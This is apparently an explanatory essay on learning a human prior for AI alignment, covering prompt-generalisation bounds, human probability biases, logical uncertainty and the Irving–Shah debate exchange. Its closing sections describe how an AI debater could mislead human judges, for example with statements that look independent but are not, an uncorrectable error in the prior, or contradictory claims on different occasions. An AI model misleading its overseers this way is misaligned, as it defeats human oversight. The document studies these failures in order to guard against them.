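The prior probability that a language model assigns to a prompt depends on the text that comes before the prompt. Madras and colleagues tested the model with no preceding text and with a short introduction saying that a prompt for detecting hate speech would follow. The prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" was about 300,000 times as probable with the introduction as without it.

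The table shows the formula's results for some of their prompts and for a string of random words. Each result is the number of examples that would guarantee, with 90% confidence, that the true error is at most 20 percentage points above the training error.

| Prompt | What the model read first | −ln P | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this hate speech?" | the introduction | 17.4 | 320 |
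| "Does this input contain hate speech?" | the introduction | 26.9 | 440 |
| "Does this input contain hate speech?" | nothing | 39.6 | 600 |
| A 30-word question about prejudice against groups | the introduction | 83.3 | 1,160 |
| 20 words drawn at random from a list of 10,000 | not applicable | 184.2 | 2,430 |

If a person writes one sentence about the task, the same prompt needs about a quarter fewer examples. Longer prompts need more, and a 400-word prompt with the same probability per word as the 30-word question would need about 14,000. GEPA's long prompts worked on new questions after far fewer trials, so this guarantee doesn't explain their success.

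Madras and colleagues also used a related bound to search for the prompt with the lowest guaranteed error, with only 150 to 300 online comments as examples. This search favours prompts that are both accurate and probable. With the introduction, it selected "Is this hate speech?", whose error was guaranteed to be at most 47%. Without the introduction, the lowest guaranteed error was 73%, after an adjustment for the number of examples. The actual errors on new comments were much lower, at 11% and 15%.

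A search for accuracy alone selected the 30-word question, which had the lowest training error, 9%, but a 14% error on new comments. This gap suggests that the question fitted the training examples too closely. Madras and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the differences between the prompts on new comments could be due to chance.

This prior measures how natural a prompt sounds, which is different from how likely it is to be true. A language model might score "label the dog a husky if there is snow" as being as natural as a description of a wolf-like dog. The guarantee wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because it covers only new cases from the same source as the training examples, and those photographs contain no huskies on grass.

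## Whether a person has a definite prior apart from the time allowed to think

Christiano's method requires people to judge how plausible a text is before they consider the data. Madras and colleagues found that the probability a language model assigns to a prompt depends heavily on the text that precedes it. People's probabilities also change with the wording of a question and the time they have to answer it. If a person has no definite prior until someone sets these conditions, it is unclear what a machine with a "human prior" would start from.

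### Causes missing from a list

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree, a diagram that sorted the possible reasons a car might fail to start into branches. People estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch would account for. One group of students saw six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. Another group saw a tree with only three of the named branches.

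| Cause | Full tree | Shortened tree |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% |
| Starting system | 20% | absent |
| Ignition system | 14% | absent |
| Vandalism or mischief | 5% | absent |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

The first group attributed 39% of failures to the three branches that the second group didn't see. The second group should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put 14% there and divided most of the rest among the branches in front of them. They presumably knew that cars have ignition systems, so the full tree would have changed their answers mainly by reminding them of something they already knew.

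Experienced garage mechanics made the same kind of mistake. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by a shortened tree, but still adjusted too little.

People may also have taken the shortened tree as a hint that the missing causes were rare, or been unsure which branch a fault belonged to. To test these explanations, Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, varied how credible the tree's source seemed and separately observed which causes people thought of and how they sorted them. They concluded that the problem arose mainly because some causes come to mind more easily than others, although unclear categories can add to it.

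### Listing the parts of an event

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, found that people often judge an event more probable when someone lists its parts. In one study, students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. Their average estimate was 58% for natural causes, but 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%.

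The true figure was about 92%, so adding up the parts gave a better answer in this case. It gave a worse one for unnatural causes. The students estimated 32% for the whole category and a total of 53% for its parts, but the true figure was about 8%.

In the theory that Tversky and Koehler built on such results, probability belongs to a description of an event instead of the event itself. Each description has a certain amount of support, s, which reflects how strong the case for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

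s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

If "natural causes" has a support of 3 and "unnatural causes" a support of 2, a person will say 60%. Replacing "natural causes" with a list of diseases might raise its support to 4.5, and she would then say 69%, even though she has learned nothing new about how people die.

A list might also work as a hint, because people assume that an experimenter mentions a cause for a reason. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. Everyone could see that the number was arbitrary, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

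### A search that stops early

*Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2017) attributes such effects to a mental search that considers only a few possibilities. In the first experiment, 59 people were told one object in a scene, such as a table. They had 20 seconds to estimate the probability that the scene also contained an object whose name began with a given letter. Some questions named only the letter. Others gave likely examples, such as "a chair, a computer, a curtain or any other object starting with C", or unlikely ones, such as a cannon, a cow and a canoe.

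The likely examples raised people's estimates and the unlikely ones lowered them. The drop conflicts with the simplest version of the theory, in which listing parts always adds support. In another experiment with 180 people, the effect of the same examples depended on the scene. A crosswalk and a cabin lowered estimates when the scene contained a sink, but not when it contained a road.

Dasgupta and colleagues model a person's thinking with the Metropolis algorithm, the search method of the Bayesian machine scientist. The person moves from one possibility to another, and her estimate is the share of her search spent on possibilities that fit the description. If she starts from a chair, she counts at least one likely object. If she starts from a cannon, she soon moves to something more probable, and most such things don't begin with C. If she searches long enough, the starting point stops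 mattering and her estimate approaches the correct posterior.

These effects should therefore be stronger when people have less time. With a five-second limit and a bonus for speed, the model fitted best with 170 steps of search, compared with 230 in the first experiment. When people had to remember three digits while answering, it fitted best with 110. However, the researchers also fitted the number of hidden objects people were imagining, which fell from six to three to two, so the steps are not a direct measure of how much people thought. The effects only partly matched the prediction. Under time pressure, faster answers showed a larger effect of likely examples but not clearly of unlikely ones, while the memory task strengthened only the effect of unlikely examples.

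Bonawitz and Griffiths (2010), in *Deconfounding Hypothesis Generation and Evaluation in Bayesian Models*, show what this does to attempts to infer a prior from behaviour. In their model, a person thinks of some hypotheses and applies Bayes's rule only to those. On average, she behaves like someone whose prior for each hypothesis is proportional to

how plausible she finds it × how likely she is to think of it.

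For example, she might find one hypothesis 60% plausible and its only rival 40% plausible, but think of the rival ten times as readily. An experimenter who ignored this difference would infer a prior of 13% for the hypothesis she favours.

They tested the idea on 40 students, who had to discover why some blocks lit up when they touched others. The rule was that stronger blocks lit up weaker ones. Half of the students first read a story in which children's heights predicted who would win a game, and the other half read one in which shirt colour did. The story about height made students more likely to produce answers that fitted the rule. When the researchers supplied several rules and asked how good each one was, the story no longer made a difference.

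This is encouraging for Christiano's method. A computer proposes the text Z and people only have to judge it, so their difficulty in thinking of hypotheses would not distort the prior. But they would still have to work out what a text implies, and that can also change their probabilities.

### A digit of pi

Someone who has never calculated the thousandth decimal digit of pi might reasonably give a probability of 1/10 that it is 7. If she then calculates it by hand, she will find that it is 9, and her probability will fall to zero without any new observation of the world. If 1/10 was her prior, calculation changed it. If her prior was zero all along, she could not have reported it before calculating.

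Standard probability theory rules out the answer of 1/10. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. The definition of pi implies every digit of pi, so anyone certain of the definition must also be certain of the digits. The requirement that a reasoner know every logical consequence of what she knows is called logical omniscience. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to calculate it to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

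The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a less demanding theory in the same year, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. Until she works out the digit, she may give some probability to each of the ten possibilities. Her probabilities can then reasonably change when she thinks further, as well as when she gets new data.

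I. J. Good, another statistician, called probabilities that change in this way "evolving" and later "dynamic". In one of his examples, a chess player who looks several moves further ahead may revise her probability of winning, although the position on the board is the same.

### Learning what a theory implies

Scientists face this problem when they judge theories. By the late nineteenth century, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for the difference. Most people regard this as strong evidence for his theory. But under Bayes's rule, a physicist who was already certain of the measurement has no reason to change her probability for the theory. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

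In 1983, Daniel Garber proposed that the physicist learned a new logical fact, that the theory implies the measurement. He treated this implication as a separate statement with its own probability. His reasoner must still recognise simple logical relations, such as that "A and B" implies A, but she need not know everything that a theory implies. Learning one of its implications can then raise or lower her probability for the theory.

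Suppose a physicist gives the theory a probability of 10%. She thinks it has a 90% chance of accounting for Mercury's orbit if it is true, and a 5% chance if it is false. When she calculates that it does, the likelihood ratio of 18 raises her odds from 1:9 to 2:1, or a probability of 67%. Someone asking for her prior would record 10% before the calculation and 67% after it.

The physicist's later answer already takes Mercury's orbit into account. If the orbit is also in D, the data that the machine will use, the machine will multiply her odds by 18 again and reach 36 to 1, or 97%. More time to think can therefore make people's priors worse for this purpose, unless they can set aside any data that the machine will count later.

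### Probabilities with a date

If a person may be unsure about logic and give any probability to a digit she hasn't calculated, it is not clear why 1/10 is more reasonable than 1/2. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed an answer in *Logical Induction* (2016), which describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day.

The probability of a statement is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A separate process slowly proves theorems. The algorithm has to set prices so that no reasonably fast trading program can win an unlimited amount of money while risking only a limited amount. For example, if tickets for "this digit is 7" cost 30 cents, a program could sell one for each of 1,000 uncalculated digits. It would receive $300 and pay out about $100. Prices near 10 cents would remove this opportunity, so 1/10 is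 a reasonable probability for someone who can find no pattern in the digits.

The probability of a statement therefore depends on the day. The probability that a digit is 7 may be close to 1/10 on an early day, and it moves towards zero or one after a program has had time to calculate the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the probability of each statement converges, and that the final probabilities obey the usual rules of probability.

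Their algorithm is far too slow to use, and the proof gives no practical limit on how long the probabilities will take to settle. Some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor disproved from a given set of axioms, and different versions of the algorithm can settle on different probabilities for them. The theory describes an ideal reasoner with growing computing power rather than a person, but it shows that a sensible reasoner's probability can depend on when someone asks for it.

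### The answer a person gives within a fixed budget

Researchers can define a person's prior as the probability she gives within a reflection budget, meaning the time, tools and help she may use before answering. This definition has the advantage of making the prior measurable. Christiano's networks would also learn from this probability, since they can imitate only the answers people give.

The fault trees show that limiting the time is not enough to define a person's prior. Both groups could think about the same question for the same time, but one gave 14% to a set of causes that the other gave 47%. We would also have to specify the wording of the question and any lists or reminders that came with it.

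A search for the best text could exploit these effects of wording. Listing the parts of "natural causes" multiplied the students' total by 1.26, which adds 0.23 to its logarithm. If a text made 100 independent claims and spelling each one out had the same effect, its score would rise by 23 points, and the search would favour it over a shorter text with the same meaning by about 10 billion to 1. The effect would probably be smaller if people judged each claim as a whole, but a search through many texts would tend to find the wordings that inflate people's answers most.

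### The limit of unlimited reflection

A person's prior could also be the probability she would reach if she thought about the matter forever without seeing new data. On this view, the shortened fault tree led the students to misreport their priors, and they would have corrected the errors with more thought. Dasgupta and colleagues' model fits this view, because its search approaches the same answer from any starting point. But the researchers built that result into the model, and experiments with limits of 5 and 20 seconds can't show that a real person given a year would reach the same answer from any starting point.

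Bramley, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models*, give reasons to doubt that a person has a definite prior apart from the time allowed to think. They argue that people find new ideas by making small, partly random changes to the ones they have. A person can have expectations only about ideas she has already developed. If this is right, she has no prior for a theory that is still many steps away from anything she has considered.

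What a person concludes may also depend on the order in which she considers ideas. A Metropolis search with unlimited time would avoid this dependence as long as it could still reach every idea. However, Bramley and colleagues suggest that people store useful pieces of old ideas and build new ones from them, which changes what they are likely to think of next.

For example, a learner might build rules by choosing at random among six options. A rule that takes five choices then has a prior probability of 1 in 7,776. If she has stored three of those choices as a single piece, she has seven options and needs three choices, so the probability rises to 1 in 343. If an earlier problem had instead led her to store a piece that this rule doesn't use, she would need five choices among seven options, and the probability would be 1 in 16,807. Two learners who began with the same options could therefore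 give the same rule probabilities that differ by a factor of 49, because they had thought about different things first.

With more and more time to think, a person's estimate of a digit of pi would settle on one value, since everyone who calculates correctly gets the same answer. It is much less clear that their judgment of a scientific theory's plausibility would settle. Even if it would, nobody can report the final judgment, so a network could not learn it from people's answers. After rejecting an oval, Kepler spent another seven years on the orbits of the planets before trying an ellipse, and he was working on a single problem.

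### A description of choices

Some theorists use probabilities to summarise how a person chooses, without claiming that she has numbers in her head. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s showed that if her preferences meet certain conditions, we can describe her as maximising expected value under some set of probabilities. Her prior is then the set of probabilities that fits her choices before she sees the data.

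This avoids the question of what she would say after endless reflection, but people's choices often fail to meet the conditions. If someone bet according to the students' average estimates, she would pay 22 cents for a ticket that paid $1 if a death was due to heart disease, 18 cents for the same ticket on cancer and 33 cents for one on any other natural cause. She would also sell a $1 ticket on natural causes in general for 58 cents. Whatever the cause of death, the payouts would cancel out and she would lose 15 cents, so no single set of probabilities fits these bets. The figures are averages, so an individual student might have been more consistent.

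In the experiment with the blocks, one prior would describe how the students came up with rules, and another would describe how they rated rules that someone gave them. As with recovering priors in the laboratory, we can't tell from a description of past choices which prior to use for a new task. Christiano's method requires the prior for rating, because people will be rating texts that a computer has found.

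### Whatever a stated procedure returns

Developers could instead define the prior as the output of a particular procedure. For example, 100 people might each spend ten minutes comparing pairs of texts, and a formula might combine their judgements. The Bayesian machine scientist's prior is defined this way. Anyone can count the operations in the same Wikipedia formulas and get the same numbers, although no person held those probabilities.

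This account makes the prior definite, and it includes the answers of one person with a fixed budget as a special case. But the procedure's output may have little to do with what people find plausible. For example, a procedure that ignored people's judgements and gave every text the same probability would be just as definite. Developers therefore need evidence that a procedure captures those judgements. They can change features that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the texts or the amount of detail in the wording, and check that the results stay nearly the same. They can also show people the results and ask whether they would accept them after more thought.

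I think this is the most useful of the four definitions for judging whether a system is limited to human level, because it specifies what the machine starts from without assuming that people would settle on one answer if they reflected. It doesn't establish whether any procedure can produce a sensible prior for a text as long as Z may need to be.

### One probability for a long text

Irving raised this problem in *Learning the Smooth Prior*, notes he wrote in 2021. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, published them in 2022 with his own comments. The formula for choosing Z needs a probability for the whole text. Irving thinks people might be able to judge single statements, although even that is hard to do accurately. He doesn't see how to combine those judgements.

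He imagines a text that describes a husky in several similar ways, including as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf and as a big, fluffy dog that is very similar to a wolf. Each statement has a probability of about 0.9. They are nearly synonymous, so the probability that they are all true is also about 0.9. If the text also makes the unrelated statement that tomatoes are usually red, the probability that everything in it is true falls to about 0.8.

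Multiplying the probabilities of four such descriptions and the statement about tomatoes would treat them all as independent and give 0.59. Fully describing how 40 true-or-false statements might depend on one another takes about 1.1 trillion numbers. Giving a probability for each statement and each pair takes only 820, but the earlier example of the four-sided die shows that these may not be enough.

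People usually base an argument on a few statements whose connections they can understand. Irving warns that someone trying to mislead them could choose statements that look independent but aren't, making a text seem much less probable than it is.

### Halving the text until one sentence remains

In his exchange with Irving, Shah suggested letting AI systems debate the probability. One system might claim that the whole text has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the product of 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half if the first is true. Its opponent might accept the figure for the first half but claim 10⁻¹¹ for the second, which makes the whole text a million times as probable. They would then divide the second half in the same way and continue until they disagreed about only one sentence.

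Thirty divisions are enough for a text of a billion sentences. At the end, a person would judge one system's claim, which might be that "a husky is a type of dog" has a probability of 0.99 and that nothing else in the text changes that probability much.

Irving replied that the systems do most of this work without a human, who considers only one or two statements at the end. If the result is still right for the whole text, the method seems to assume that probabilities for pairs of statements determine the rest. Shah disagreed, saying that the last claim is about one sentence in light of all the others, so a person can't settle it immediately and the systems must keep debating it, quoting any passages that matter. He thought that if this were impossible, debate about ordinary questions should be impossible for the same reason.

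Irving didn't accept this, because people may be able to check debates on some questions but not others. Neither of them knew what the rest of such a debate would look like, which he took as some evidence that no workable version exists, or at least that finding one would take effort.

The disagreement matters most when the evidence is spread across many passages. If one passage in a library makes a sentence very unlikely, an honest debater can quote it. But 1,000 passages might each change the odds by only 1%. Together they could change the odds by a factor of about 21,000, although any passage the debater quoted would look unimportant.

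Shah saw three ways to deal with misleading arguments of this kind. Developers could find a way to rule them out, show that a slightly wrong prior does little harm, or let people consider larger groups of statements as AI systems become more capable. Irving favoured a weaker form of the first, in which developers leave enough room for error, but he also thought that learning the prior might not work. He compared the hopeful case to a well-designed numerical calculation. Computers round their numbers, but if someone has proved that the resulting error stays within a certain limit, even a very intelligent opponent can't find inputs that push the error past that limit.

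A modest error in the prior often does little harm, because the amount of data needed to correct it grows only with the logarithm of the error. This is less reassuring when an AI system chooses the error, since it could choose one that the data can't correct.

### Consistency between debates

A debater can also mislead people without saying anything that looks wrong in a single debate. Irving imagines a long loop of statements, each similar to the next. A debate covers only a small part of the loop, so the debater can claim that whichever part is under discussion has a high probability, even if the probabilities for the whole loop can't all be right.

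For example, the loop might contain 100 possibilities, exactly one of which is true. A debater that gives five neighbouring possibilities 15% each has assigned them 75% in total, which may be reasonable. If it does the same for every group of five, the total is 1,500% instead of 100%. The students who estimated causes of death made a milder version of this mistake. Irving suggests sampling probabilities from all around the loop to estimate the total, then training the system to lower them if the total is too high. He thinks learning the prior would need some such check, which ordinary debate lacks.

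He takes another example from the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen argues that government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage only if it doesn't. An AI system might defend both policies on different days. If both policies came up in the same debate, an opponent could ask it how supply behaves and expose the contradiction.

Hubinger suggests allowing such questions between debates, which he calls "cross-examination of the zeroth debater". An opponent could ask a copy of the system that hasn't yet seen the current question, then show the judge that its answer contradicts what the system is now claiming. This would push a system to have one consistent set of beliefs instead of a convenient answer for each occasion. But he accepts that a related method fails when no short explanation can show a person the inconsistency, and the same limit seems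 to apply here. A partial remedy is to let the debate include links to longer material, which a person could explore with the system's help.

Irving still considered the problem hard to avoid when he commented on *Notes on Learning the Prior*. He wrote that if some of what an AI system knows is statistical, explaining it to people will require a simplifying assumption. Either probabilities based on that assumption must be close enough to the truth to be safe, or developers must find a way to make the system act only on knowledge that people can understand.

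People may have opinions about many of the sentences in a long text but no opinion about the whole. The chosen procedure then has to construct that opinion, because there is no existing probability for it to measure.

### What a larger budget changes

The physicist's case also shows how the budget affects claims about a machine's advantage. Suppose that working out everything her theory implies multiplies its odds by 18, and that new data, which don't overlap with what she already knows, multiply them by another 50. A machine that works out the implications and uses the new data reaches odds of 100 to 1. The table compares three budgets for recording her prior, assuming that she can work out only some of the implications in a week.

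| Budget | Her recorded prior | Machine's gain from computation | Machine's gain from new data | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 10% | 18 times | 50 times | 100 to 1 |
| One week | 25% | 6 times | 50 times | 100 to 1 |
| One year, with assistants | 67% | none | 50 times | 100 to 1 |

The machine and its conclusion are the same in every row, but with a larger budget we attribute more of its gain to the human prior and less to computation. With a budget of one minute, we would say the machine went well beyond the human prior through computation alone, while with a budget of a year, we would say it only read more data.

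If the budget also includes AI assistants that can read D for her, the machine also loses its advantage from new data. With amplification or debate, the "person" who sets the standard may then be nearly the same system as the machine. The machine couldn't outperform such a person, but this would place almost no limit on what it could do.

Anyone who objects that a system is capped at human level therefore needs to state how long the people it is compared with have to think, and how long the people who supply its prior and likelihoods have, since these times can differ. A system that starts from one-minute judgements might still outperform someone who has a year to think, if it has enough data and the judgements give some probability to the truth. It might also do worse than she would, if the year let her notice that two texts that fit D equally well make different predictions about D*, and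 that only one of them makes sense.
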